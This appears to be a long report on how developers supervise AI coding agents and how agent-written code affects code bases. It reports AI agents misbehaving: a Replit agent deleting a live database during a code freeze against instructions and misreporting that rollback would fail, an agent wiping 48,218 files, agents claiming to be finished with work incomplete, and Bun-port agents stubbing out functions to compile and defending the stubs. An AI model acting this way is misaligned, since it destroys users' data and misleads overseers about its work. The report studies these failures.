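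Agents did more work per prompt for users who knew more about the problem. A prompt from a user rated a novice at the task typically led to about five agent actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Expertise here means knowing the subject, so an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Sessions rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so it may have rated some users as more expert because their sessions went smoothly.

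### Seven stages of supervision

For *The Work Behind Delegation*, researchers watched 19 developers with at least three years' experience use their usual agents for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects. The developers talked through their work and afterwards drew diagrams of how they supervise the agents. The researchers derived seven stages from these.

| Stage | What the developer does | What comes next |
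|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and success criteria, often revising them with an AI | Monitor or wait |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and edits | Review, or a new plan if something is fundamentally wrong |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Monitor or review |
| Review | Reads the changes, runs tests and tries the feature | Teach, manual fix or finish |
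| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Monitor or wait, then review |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code by hand | Review |
| Update assets (optional) | Records lessons in files that later sessions can use | The next plan |

The framework adapts Sheridan's account of how people supervise machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan's supervisor makes a plan, then separately translates it into commands. A coding agent can work from a plan in plain language, so the plan also serves as the first instruction, and after that the developer teaches the agent only by correcting it. The researchers showed participants Sheridan's stages before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced the drawings.

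### One feature, from plan to rebuilding

One participant, a full-stack developer, was adding diagram support to a math generator. This developer gives the agent acceptance conditions and matching tests, then does other work or watches YouTube while it runs. To review the result, the developer first checks how many of the tests pass, then tries the feature by hand, pressing and typing things at random to see what breaks.

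Suppose the generator writes geometry exercises, and the acceptance conditions require each exercise to have a diagram showing the right lengths. The agent writes the drawing code, runs the tests, fixes what fails and stops when everything passes. The developer then tries the generator by hand and finds a triangle whose labels are beside the wrong sides. The tests missed this because they checked only that the right numbers appeared somewhere in the picture.

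The developer can now correct the code in one of three ways. The usual way is to teach the agent by describing the fault, after which the agent rewrites the labelling and adds a test for it. Another participant said that most such corrections supply something the original instructions had left out. The second way is to fix the code by hand, which may be quicker if the fault is a single wrong number. A developer repairing a trading system made a manual fix for that reason. The third way is to go back to the plan. If the agent has drawn each diagram as a fixed picture, but the generator needs to redraw it for every new set of numbers, patching the labels won't help and most of the code has to be discarded.

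A developer who monitors the agent might notice the fixed pictures after a few minutes and stop it. One who is watching YouTube will find out at the review, after the agent has built everything else on top of them. Waiting for the review frees up the developer's time, but a bad plan then takes more work to fix.

The researchers also applied the framework to 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. Many developers in these threads put more effort into planning so that they would have less to watch and correct later. One recommended writing down in advance what counts as finished, for example "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes". Under the cost rule, they accept a longer brief (b) in return for less checking (v) and a better chance of a usable result (p). This is sensible, but nobody has measured how well it works, and the researchers leave that question for future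 studies.

Developers also delegate part of the supervision. Some have a model from one company review code written by another company's model, expecting the two to miss different errors. Others use hooks, scripts that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. One developer's hook runs the most relevant test after each edit, so the agent sees any error message before it builds on a broken change. Hooks keep running throughout a long session, while an agent can lose track of written instructions.

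### How much freedom developers give their agents

In August and September 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed people who already used coding agents. Participants were recruited through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and were offered $6 for a valid response. The study received 583 submissions and removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated or otherwise invalid, including five from self-identified bots. It removed another 251, all from the social media channel, because they took less than 13 minutes on a survey designed for 20 to 30. A manual check removed seven more, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which left 203 responses.

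Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. The share who answered 4 or 5 was highest for testing, at 53%, and documentation, at 51%. It was lowest for security and compliance, at 39%, and planning, at 34%. Answers varied widely for every activity. For example, 12% supervised agents closely on testing, and 13% let them work independently on planning.

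In a statistical model of these ratings, differences between developers' overall levels explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between the activities' averages explained 2.1%. Neither explained the remaining 70.3%. In standard deviations, developers differed from one another about 3.6 times as much as activities did.

The survey shows that developers agree very little on which activities deserve more freedom for agents, but it doesn't show that they ignore the task when deciding how much to give. Suppose one developer gives agents a 5 for testing and a 1 for planning, while another does the opposite. Both adjust their supervision to the task, yet both developers average 3, and so do both activities, so neither the developer nor the activity explains any of the variation. In the survey, the 70.3% of variation left unexplained includes patterns like this along with noise in people's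 answers, and the two can't be separated because each person rated each activity only once.

For *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at Microsoft about where they did and didn't want AI in their work over the next one to three years. The answers reflect what developers would accept, which may differ from what they do. After screening, written answers from 448 people remained, yielding 1,535 task-level responses. Three language models sorted these responses onto a five-level scale, and two researchers who checked a sample agreed closely with the models.

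| Highest level the developer would accept | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| No AI, suggestions only, or work that takes effect only after the developer approves it | 74% |
| AI decides and acts, and the developer may veto | 10% |
| AI decides and acts alone | 16% |

The median response was to let AI produce the work but require approval. For design and planning, and for work such as mentoring and communication, the median was to accept only suggestions. Developers accepted the most autonomy in testing, code review and security. Responses differed more clearly by type of work than in the survey of agent users, but they again depended heavily on the person. The factors that Choudhuri and colleagues measured, including the type of work, together explained about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Including each person's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy raised this to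 49%.

Different concerns mattered at different points on the scale. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. As one said of code review, "marking my approval puts my name on it". Accountability had no clear effect on whether they would then make their approval optional. They were less willing to do that when they identified with the task, and more willing when the task was demanding. The effect of demand was small, with the odds rising by 20% for each standard deviation, but it is a little worrying because the most demanding tasks are probably also the ones where an agent's mistakes are hardest to see.

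### Keeping work and stepping in

The agent users gave three main reasons for sometimes working without an agent. Of these users, 59% said doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% expected guiding and correcting the agent to take more effort than the task. The third reason, given by 51%, was wanting to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill, which can apply even when using the agent would take less effort.

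Anthropic's own staff described similar habits when the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). They tended to delegate work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring, and to keep design decisions for themselves. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of it. Some took the phrase to mean no checking and others to mean light checking, so the 20% figure is only a rough guide. The answers also weren't anonymous, and employees may have been reluctant to criticise their employer's product.

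When developers in the 2026 survey stepped in while an agent was working, it was mostly because the agent had the wrong idea.

| Reason for intervening | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had asked for | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
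| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code and found that the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. This fits what participants in the observational study said about teaching, and it suggests that agents would often avoid a later correction by asking a question at the start. In the survey, 57% of respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

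An even larger share, 65%, wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, but only about a third had intervened over a risky command. Dangerous commands may be rare, or people may not notice them.

### Approving what an agent does

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, ran into this danger in July 2025 with an agent from Replit, an online platform for building and running software. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. It had been instructed to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier state wouldn't work (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin recovered the data manually.

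The instruction to show changes first was only text in the model's input, and it didn't stop the surrounding software from carrying out the deletion. Reading the agent's code wouldn't have helped either, since the damage was to the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had since separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and begun work on a planning-only mode for the agent. With the databases separated, a bad command during development should destroy only test data, even if the agent ignores its instructions.

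Approving an agent's actions takes a different kind of judgement from reviewing code. A reviewer reads code that already exists and can come back to it later, while someone approving a command has to predict what it will do, usually in the middle of other work. In the survey of agent users, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

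Of the people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often did this for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who didn't. That gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many actions they approve. Quick approval isn't always a mistake, since someone who has seen the same harmless test command fifty times has little to gain from studying it again.

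Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested whether people notice a dangerous permission request. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

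The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a real database, and 13.6% may be too low for ordinary work. Low stakes less easily explain why people did worse as sessions went on, since the stakes were just as low at the start. That decline is good evidence for what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans, so they do object when deciding what to build.

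Anthropic cites these results to justify making the automatic check the default in its own product, Claude Code, a change it began in August 2026 on most individual and team plans. The check did better in the comparison but still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic recommends that people review actions themselves when changing important live systems.

Even an attentive person can't always tell what a command will do. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a developer who told Claude Code to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. After ten tasks that went well, the agent cleared out a test copy containing 614 folders that were pointers to the originals. In less than two minutes, it deleted 48,218 working files and the saved history that could have restored them. The story rests on the developer's own Reddit post, which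 is no longer online. But a request to delete a test copy would look harmless to almost anyone who didn't know that its folders pointed to the originals. A backup on another machine would have protected the files better than a more careful reading of the command.

### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users.

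Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions suggests that many people are still paying attention, but the records show only when somebody interrupted, not whether anyone was watching the other 91% of turns. People who stay with the product for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start.

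Anthropic's own staff stepped in an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they seem to have had less to correct. Long unattended runs were still rare among users in general. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in January 2026 only about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes.

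These records may conflict less than they seem to with the answers from Microsoft, where only 26% of responses accepted AI that acts without required approval. A developer can let an agent run commands without approving each one and still read the finished code before merging it. That developer requires approval on the Microsoft scale, but the session counts as fully automatic in Anthropic's records.

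### Less work, but demanding work

Most of the agent users said agents had reduced their workload (83%) and the mental effort their tasks required (72%). Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, and half of all respondents reported both this level of demand and a lighter workload. The hardest activities were understanding code they hadn't written, keeping track of changes across files and sessions, and dealing with uncertainty about whether the work was correct and complete.

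These answers can all be true, because a developer who used to spend a day typing, looking things up and debugging may now spend two hours on close reading, which is less work overall but harder by the hour. The survey can't show that supervising is more tiring than programming, because the researchers didn't ask people to rate how demanding it was to write the same code themselves. Agents also add to the strain by reporting that they have finished when parts are missing or broken, which 41% of respondents often saw.

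The strain matters for quality if tired people check less. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it more demanding to monitor an agent while doing other things were more likely to agree. The correlation was weak, about 0.24, and causation could run either way, since people who don't understand the code may find monitoring harder. Some of Anthropic's staff worried that, over the longer term, people who delegate coding may lose the skills they need to supervise an agent, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Some engineers deliberately solve problems without AI to stay in practice.

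Self-reports are weak evidence for some of these claims. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, so the 83% who reported a lighter workload don't necessarily finish sooner. Reports of how tiring the work feels are more trustworthy, since the researchers wanted to measure that feeling. Reports of careful checking are less trustworthy, because people may not notice what they have stopped reading. In the testers' experiment, 86% approved a dangerous command. The survey also left out people who had given up on agents, who might have described the work less favourably.

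The researchers asked what would make people give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% cited more reliable work, and 59% cited limits on what an agent can touch, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo it. Better models will help with reliability, but the other changes depend mostly on the software around the model and how a team sets it up. Teams could already do more about these, since only 20% of the respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

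## What agent-written changes do to a code base

A developer supervising an agent judges one change at a time, but the changes accumulate in the code base. The best evidence on the combined effect comes from open-source projects, because their code and review records are public.

### From issue to merge

Suppose a visitor reports that the password reset site sends every email twice. The report becomes an issue, an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests. An agent takes the issue and works on a branch, a separate copy of the code where edits don't affect the main version. When it has a fix, it opens a pull request. The project's server then builds the program and runs the test suite, a step called continuous integration. A person reads the change and may ask for corrections, which the agent makes on the same branch. A maintainer, someone allowed to change the main version, then merges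 the branch or closes the pull request without merging.

Agents enter the development process at different points. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), GitHub's Copilot agent can write a change and open a pull request after a maintainer assigns it an issue, while Cognition's Devin can explore a code base and select tasks itself. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) found that in popular projects, 58% of agents' pull requests and 75% of people's had no explicit review.

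### Which changes projects merge

Li and colleagues built a dataset called AIDev from 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by 22 June 2025. OpenAI's Codex, then about five weeks old, accounted for 90% of them. To compare agents with people, the researchers kept only projects with more than 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), which left 7,122 agent pull requests. They then sampled 6,628 pull requests by people from the same projects.

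| Who wrote the change | Merged | Rejected | Median hours to merge | Median hours to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 3.9 | 27.6 |
| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.2 | 93.9 |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 17.2 | 4.6 |

The merged and rejected shares don't add up to 100%, presumably because some pull requests were still open. Among decided pull requests, the merge rate rises to 54% for Copilot and 75% for Codex, compared with 83% for people. Agents still do worse, but the gap is smaller than in the raw rates. Copilot also opens its pull request before it has finished the work, so its merge rate includes failed attempts that another agent's user might discard in private. The figures for Cursor and Claude Code are based on fewer than 150 pull requests each.

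Documentation was an exception. Projects merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes and 76.5% of people's, perhaps because poor wording can't break the program. A typical successful Codex change waited 18 minutes to be merged. Maintainers may have quickly seen that the change was fine, or they may not have checked it carefully.

This study's evidence on complexity comes from one developer on one project, who submitted 164 Codex pull requests in five days after writing 176 without it in three and a half years. Of the Codex changes, 9.1% altered the code's cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it), compared with 23.3% of the earlier ones. The agent's changes were simpler individually, but 15 of them altered complexity in five days, compared with 41 of the earlier changes in three and a half years, so total complexity can still build up much faster.

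*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) enlarged the dataset to 932,791 pull requests, with a curated subset of 33,596 from projects with over 100 stars. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of that subset. The apparent big improvement partly reflects Codex, which wrote 65% of the subset and had a merge rate of 83%. The other four agents had a combined merge rate of 51%. Bug fixes were harder still for those four, with 46% rejected according to *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026).

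### Why projects reject them

Ehsani and colleagues read 600 of the rejected pull requests, spread across the five agents, and gave each a main reason.

| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Nobody engaged with it before it closed | 228 |
| Duplicate of another pull request | 142 |
| Failed build or tests | 99 |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Other, such as the wrong branch or a licence problem | 35 |
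| No longer accessible | 38 |

Faults in the code explain only 133 of the 600 unmerged pull requests. Some of the 228 that maintainers ignored may also have been bad, if maintainers saw that at a glance and didn't comment. But a duplicate can be good code. One maintainer closed a pull request because a later one combined several changes, which is a normal way to tidy up. A developer who has an agent try a task three times and keeps the best attempt will produce two rejections but may be happy with the agent. Merge rates therefore depend on how people use the agent and how much attention a project can spare, as well as on code quality.

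### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tracked whole projects, rather than single pull requests, after they adopted the AI code editor Cursor. Developers can store a file of instructions for Cursor with their code, and the study used the date this file first appeared as the adoption date. It identified 806 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Most were small, with a median of three contributors.

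A project that tries a new tool may already be growing faster than others. To allow for this, the researchers estimated each project's probability of adopting Cursor from its age, its monthly activity over the previous six months, and its total activity before that. They matched each adopter with up to three non-adopters that had a similar probability and the same main programming language, which gave 1,380 comparison projects. Then they compared how the two groups changed. If adopters went from 1,000 added lines a month to 1,500 while their matches went from 1,000 to 1,200, the estimated effect of Cursor would be 300 lines a month. This method assumes that without Cursor the two groups would have changed in parallel, as they roughly did before adoption.

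In the first month, adopters made 55% more commits than expected and added three to five times as many lines. The gain in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and after that neither measure showed a significant gain. The lasting increases were in warnings from static analysis (software that scans code for likely faults without running it), which rose by 30% on average, and in a measure of how hard the code is to follow, which rose by 42% on average.

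Warnings and complexity are both totals for the whole code base, so they rise as a project grows, even if its quality stays the same. Once He and colleagues controlled for size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. This adjusted figure is the better estimate of how much harder Cursor made the code to follow.

### How complexity slows later work

Suppose the function that resets a password checks whether the link has been used, whether it has expired, whether the account is locked and whether the request came through a second email address. These four yes-or-no conditions give up to 16 combinations. A fifth makes up to 32, and whoever adds it, human or agent, must work out which combinations matter and test them. Each extra condition is easy to write but makes the next change harder.

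He and colleagues used month-to-month changes in their projects to estimate how much complexity reduces later output. In their model, the lines a project adds next month vary with this month's complexity raised to the power −0.718, other things equal. Doubling complexity would leave 2^−0.718, or about 61%, of the output. (The paper reports a 64.5% loss, which doesn't match its coefficient.) A 42% rise in complexity would leave about 78%.

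A 22% loss is large, but it can't explain why the whole gain disappeared. By the same model, complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the boost from Cursor. In the view of He and colleagues, many developers also lost enthusiasm and used Cursor less, and output stayed higher in months when people were still editing its instruction file. The study therefore suggests that complexity reduced output, but also that many developers stopped using Cursor. It covers the models of 2024 and early 2025, and many projects in both groups probably used other AI tools.

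### Adding agents to an AI editor

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied nearly the same method to projects that began receiving pull requests from coding agents, mostly in mid-2025. They separated projects that had already used an AI editor from those with no visible trace of one.

| Average change after agents arrived | No AI editor (401 projects) | AI editor first (117 projects) |
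|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Agents seem to have added little output in projects where developers already had AI in the editor, but complexity rose both in those projects and in projects without it. These results can't rank the two kinds of tool, because no group switched from agents to editors, and the projects that started with an editor were also busier and more popular. Those projects may have had less spare capacity to review what agents sent. Their complexity was also unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so something besides agents was probably raising it too.

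### Merged, passing, secure and maintainable

Whether an agent's change is merged, passes its tests, is secure and is easy to maintain are separate questions, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others. A merged change is one that somebody accepted, and a passing change does what the tests check. Security depends on what an attacker could make the code do, and maintainability depends on how easily someone can change it later. For example, an agent's password-reset feature could be merged and pass every test but still let an attacker forge the address in the reset link. A second version could be secure today but so tangled that the next programmer to change it breaks it.

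*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones in Python projects. The agents' changes were no more likely to introduce ordinary bugs, and most differences between the two groups weren't significant. Because the study covered only merged changes, the result reflects the projects' checks as well as the agents' skill. The data also end in November 2025, which left little time for slower-developing faults to appear.

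There is less evidence on security. The warnings in the Cursor study combine security problems with other faults, and He and colleagues describe earlier experiments as mixed on whether developers write more or less secure code with AI. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) cites work showing that AI-generated code can pass functional tests and still contain vulnerabilities, but this doesn't establish how common such vulnerabilities are in merged changes.

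In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took tasks from real projects, deleted the bodies of the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests. An agent then attempted the next bug fix or feature once on the human code and once on the agent's. It succeeded less often on the agent code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task set, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

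Standard complexity measures mostly failed to predict which tasks would go wrong, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the complexity figures from the Cursor study. Differences in how the code validated input and handled errors were better predictors. For example, two versions of a function might both reject an empty email address, one by raising an error and the other by returning nothing. If no test checks for the error, both versions pass, but a later feature that relies on the error works only with the first.

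Agents did the later work in this experiment, but in practice people do most of it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) finds that people make almost nine in ten of the later commits that modify agent code. It also warns against judging AI code by how long it lasts. In one project, 17% of the 332 lines an agent wrote under human supervision later changed, compared with 93% of the human lines. In another project, the figures were 73% and 1%.

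### The burden on maintainers

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. A stranger can now produce a plausible change in minutes, but the maintainer still has to read it. The contributor saves time on writing, while the maintainer does the checking (v in the cost rule).

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares 2025 activity in 294 widely used projects with a forecast based on the previous two years. There were 6.8% more pull requests than forecast, or about 520 extra a week. The overall merge rate hardly changed, but for people who contributed only once it was 18% lower than expected. This implies a fall from about 50% to 41%, so maintainers had to consider roughly five of these pull requests for every two they merged, up from four.

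An extra 6.8% is a small increase, and one-time contributors sent only about 25 of the extra 520. There was also no comparison group, so the effect of anything else that changed in 2025 is counted as an effect of AI. The averages don't show how unevenly the load is spread across projects. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests marked as "slop", meaning junk produced with AI. It found 1,786 by the end of July 2026, in only 76 projects, two of which had 42% of the total. The monthly number rose from 62 in January to 335 in July. These counts are minimums, since most maintainers who dislike a change close it without using the word.

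Maintainers closed half of the unmerged slop within about six hours, and only 14% of the authors had disclosed up front that they used AI. The work is dispiriting, even if each case takes little time. In a mailing-list discussion that Afroz and colleagues analysed, one participant had enjoyed reviewing newcomers' flawed first attempts because they showed a genuine effort to learn, but wrote that now "it feels like we are doing free work for robots". Some projects have become less open to outsiders. In January 2026 cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying outsiders for security reports after the share of valid ones fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. Such measures save time now, but they keep out newcomers who might have become maintainers.

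### Better tests and AI reviewers

In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 73% said they were likely to adopt stricter automatic checks, and 48% said they were likely to adopt AI reviewers as a first filter. There is also better evidence for tests than for AI reviewers.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of three tasks from real projects. The agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the original developers' code and once from their own earlier changes. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own changes. In one sequence, an agent split some input wrongly in the first task, then reused the faulty logic in the second and failed that task too. It solved the second task when it started from the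 developers' code.

Two-thirds of the agent-built starting points already failed tests from earlier tasks. Where the inherited code passed them all, and the next task wasn't already solved, the disadvantage disappeared (+2.7 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 6.1). This suggests that a team can avoid most of the disadvantage by refusing to build on failing code. However, Patel and colleagues found a disadvantage even in code that passed its tests. Some of their tasks involved long edits across many files in professional code bases, while Pan and colleagues' projects had a median of only 1,744 lines. Pan and colleagues also used tests that the agents never saw and that were checked carefully against each task, and few volunteer projects have tests that thorough. No test suite would have caught the 142 duplicates among the 600 rejections.

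*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopted agents. To test whether AI review reduces maintainers' workload, Xu and colleagues compared 689 maintainers whose projects began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 who never used it. Afterwards, the first group handled 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. Copilot-reviewed changes from human accounts merged slightly faster, but the advantage shrank as changes got longer. Copilot-reviewed changes from bots merged more slowly, although most of these bots follow fixed rules, such as updating a library on schedule, and only 1.7% of all pull requests came from AI agents' accounts.

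Xu and colleagues conclude that the reviewer adds to maintainers' burden by attracting more contributions. But nobody measured maintainers' time, so they may instead have done more work in the same hours. Either way, they didn't have less to review. A reviewer may also miss the same problems as the agent it checks. In Li and colleagues' 2025 data, 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests came from Copilot's own reviewer.

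## Rebuilding existing programs: Bun and GitHub's Copilot agent

Agents can also replace a whole program at once, which produces far more code than the pull requests that already strain reviewers. Two widely used tools were rewritten this way in 2026. Jarred Sumner had agents translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. Both projects come close to the fifth working level, AI-built products with human review, because agents wrote most of the new code and people read only part of it.

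### The old program as a standard for testing

Software companies have long been wary of rewriting programs that work. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) quotes the programmer Joel Spolsky, who in 2000 called Netscape's rewrite "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make". A rewrite can take a team years, and users may get a program that does what the old one did.

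That sameness helps agents. The old program already shows what the new one must do, so the brief (b in the cost rule) can be short for the size of the job. Much of the checking (v) can be automated, and an agent can keep retrying a failed piece until it passes.

Suppose a team moves the password reset site to another language. It could record ten thousand requests to the old site, send each one to both versions, and compare the resulting pages, emails and database entries. The old version supplies the expected answer to each request, so nobody has to work it out. The comparison has to ignore the random tokens, and it will also flag some improvements as differences. If the old site still turns the plus in `ana+shop@example.com` into a space and the new one doesn't, a person has to decide which behaviour to keep.

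Kling (2026) applied this standard when moving parts of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine to Rust, requiring the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, whereas Kling would have expected it to take several months by hand. Kling chose what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, so this was closer to role reversal.

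Comparing a rewritten program with the original can only reveal differences that the test inputs trigger. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that runs both programs on the same inputs, generates extra edge cases, and plants deliberate faults to see whether the tests catch them. The last step is valuable because a weak test suite passes bad translations as well as good ones.

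The old code may also leave things out. Osmani (2026) points out in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that in older projects, some of what other teams depend on isn't recorded in the repository. Even ten thousand recorded requests could miss a report that the accounts department runs once a year.

### Bun: 1,448 files in 11 days

Bun gets over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model for much of the port.

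The rewrite was meant to reduce memory errors. In Zig, programmers must specify where the program releases memory it no longer needs. Bun's programmers sometimes forgot to do this, released the same memory twice or used it after releasing it, which caused leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes and inserts much of the clean-up automatically. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port by hand, with no time for other improvements, and says the team would never have done it.

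Sumner decided at the start that the agents would translate everything at once, because a half-translated program needs temporary code to connect its two halves. He also decided that they would keep the Rust as close as possible to the Zig and leave improvements for later. He then spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the results became a porting guide. Agents wrote a second document on how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Other agents checked the two documents against each other, and Sumner read them over.

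After a trial on three files, the agents started on all 1,448. For each file, one Claude instance translated the code, two reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught a memory error in code that the compiler had accepted. The code handed a data pipe to a library that closes pipes after a short delay, but Rust would have freed the pipe's memory immediately. The library would then have used memory that was no longer valid and freed it a second time.

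At the peak, 64 Claudes worked in four copies of the project. Two minutes into the first full run, they were interfering with each other by running commands that shelve or discard unsaved changes, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. Later, when asked to make the code compile, agents replaced broken functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. In both cases he changed the process and let the agents redo the code, which uses one person's time more efficiently than repairing files by hand.

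When the agents finished the first translation, none of it worked. After they reorganised it into about a hundred separately compiled parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which they divided among themselves. The next step was to run the test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so could test the Rust version without changes. The first run on the project's server had failures in 972 test files. Two days later, 23 files still had failures, and after another day and a half the whole suite passed on Linux.

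Sumner required every test to pass on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with none deleted or skipped. On Linux, there were about 60,600 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. He also confirmed that the tests were running and tried some commands himself before merging the change, which added just over a million lines, on 14 May. The AI work before the merge cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

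After the merge, Bun offered the Rust version as a "canary", an early version for people who choose to try it. The database company Prisma ran the same test script on the old and new versions to see whether a memory leak remained, and later put the Rust version into production. Claude Code switched to it on 17 June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy. According to Sumner, "barely anyone noticed" the change. This is good evidence that the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses work, but it shows little about the rest. Unlike people who tried the canary, Claude Code's users hadn't chosen an early version. Bun (2026) released version 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, on 20 August.

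### GitHub: one component at a time

The Copilot runtime is the program that manages sessions, tools and calls to the model. GitHub's command-line agent and editors such as VS Code use it. The old version needed Node.js, a separate program that runs JavaScript. GitHub wanted programs written in six languages to be able to load the runtime directly, without Node.js.

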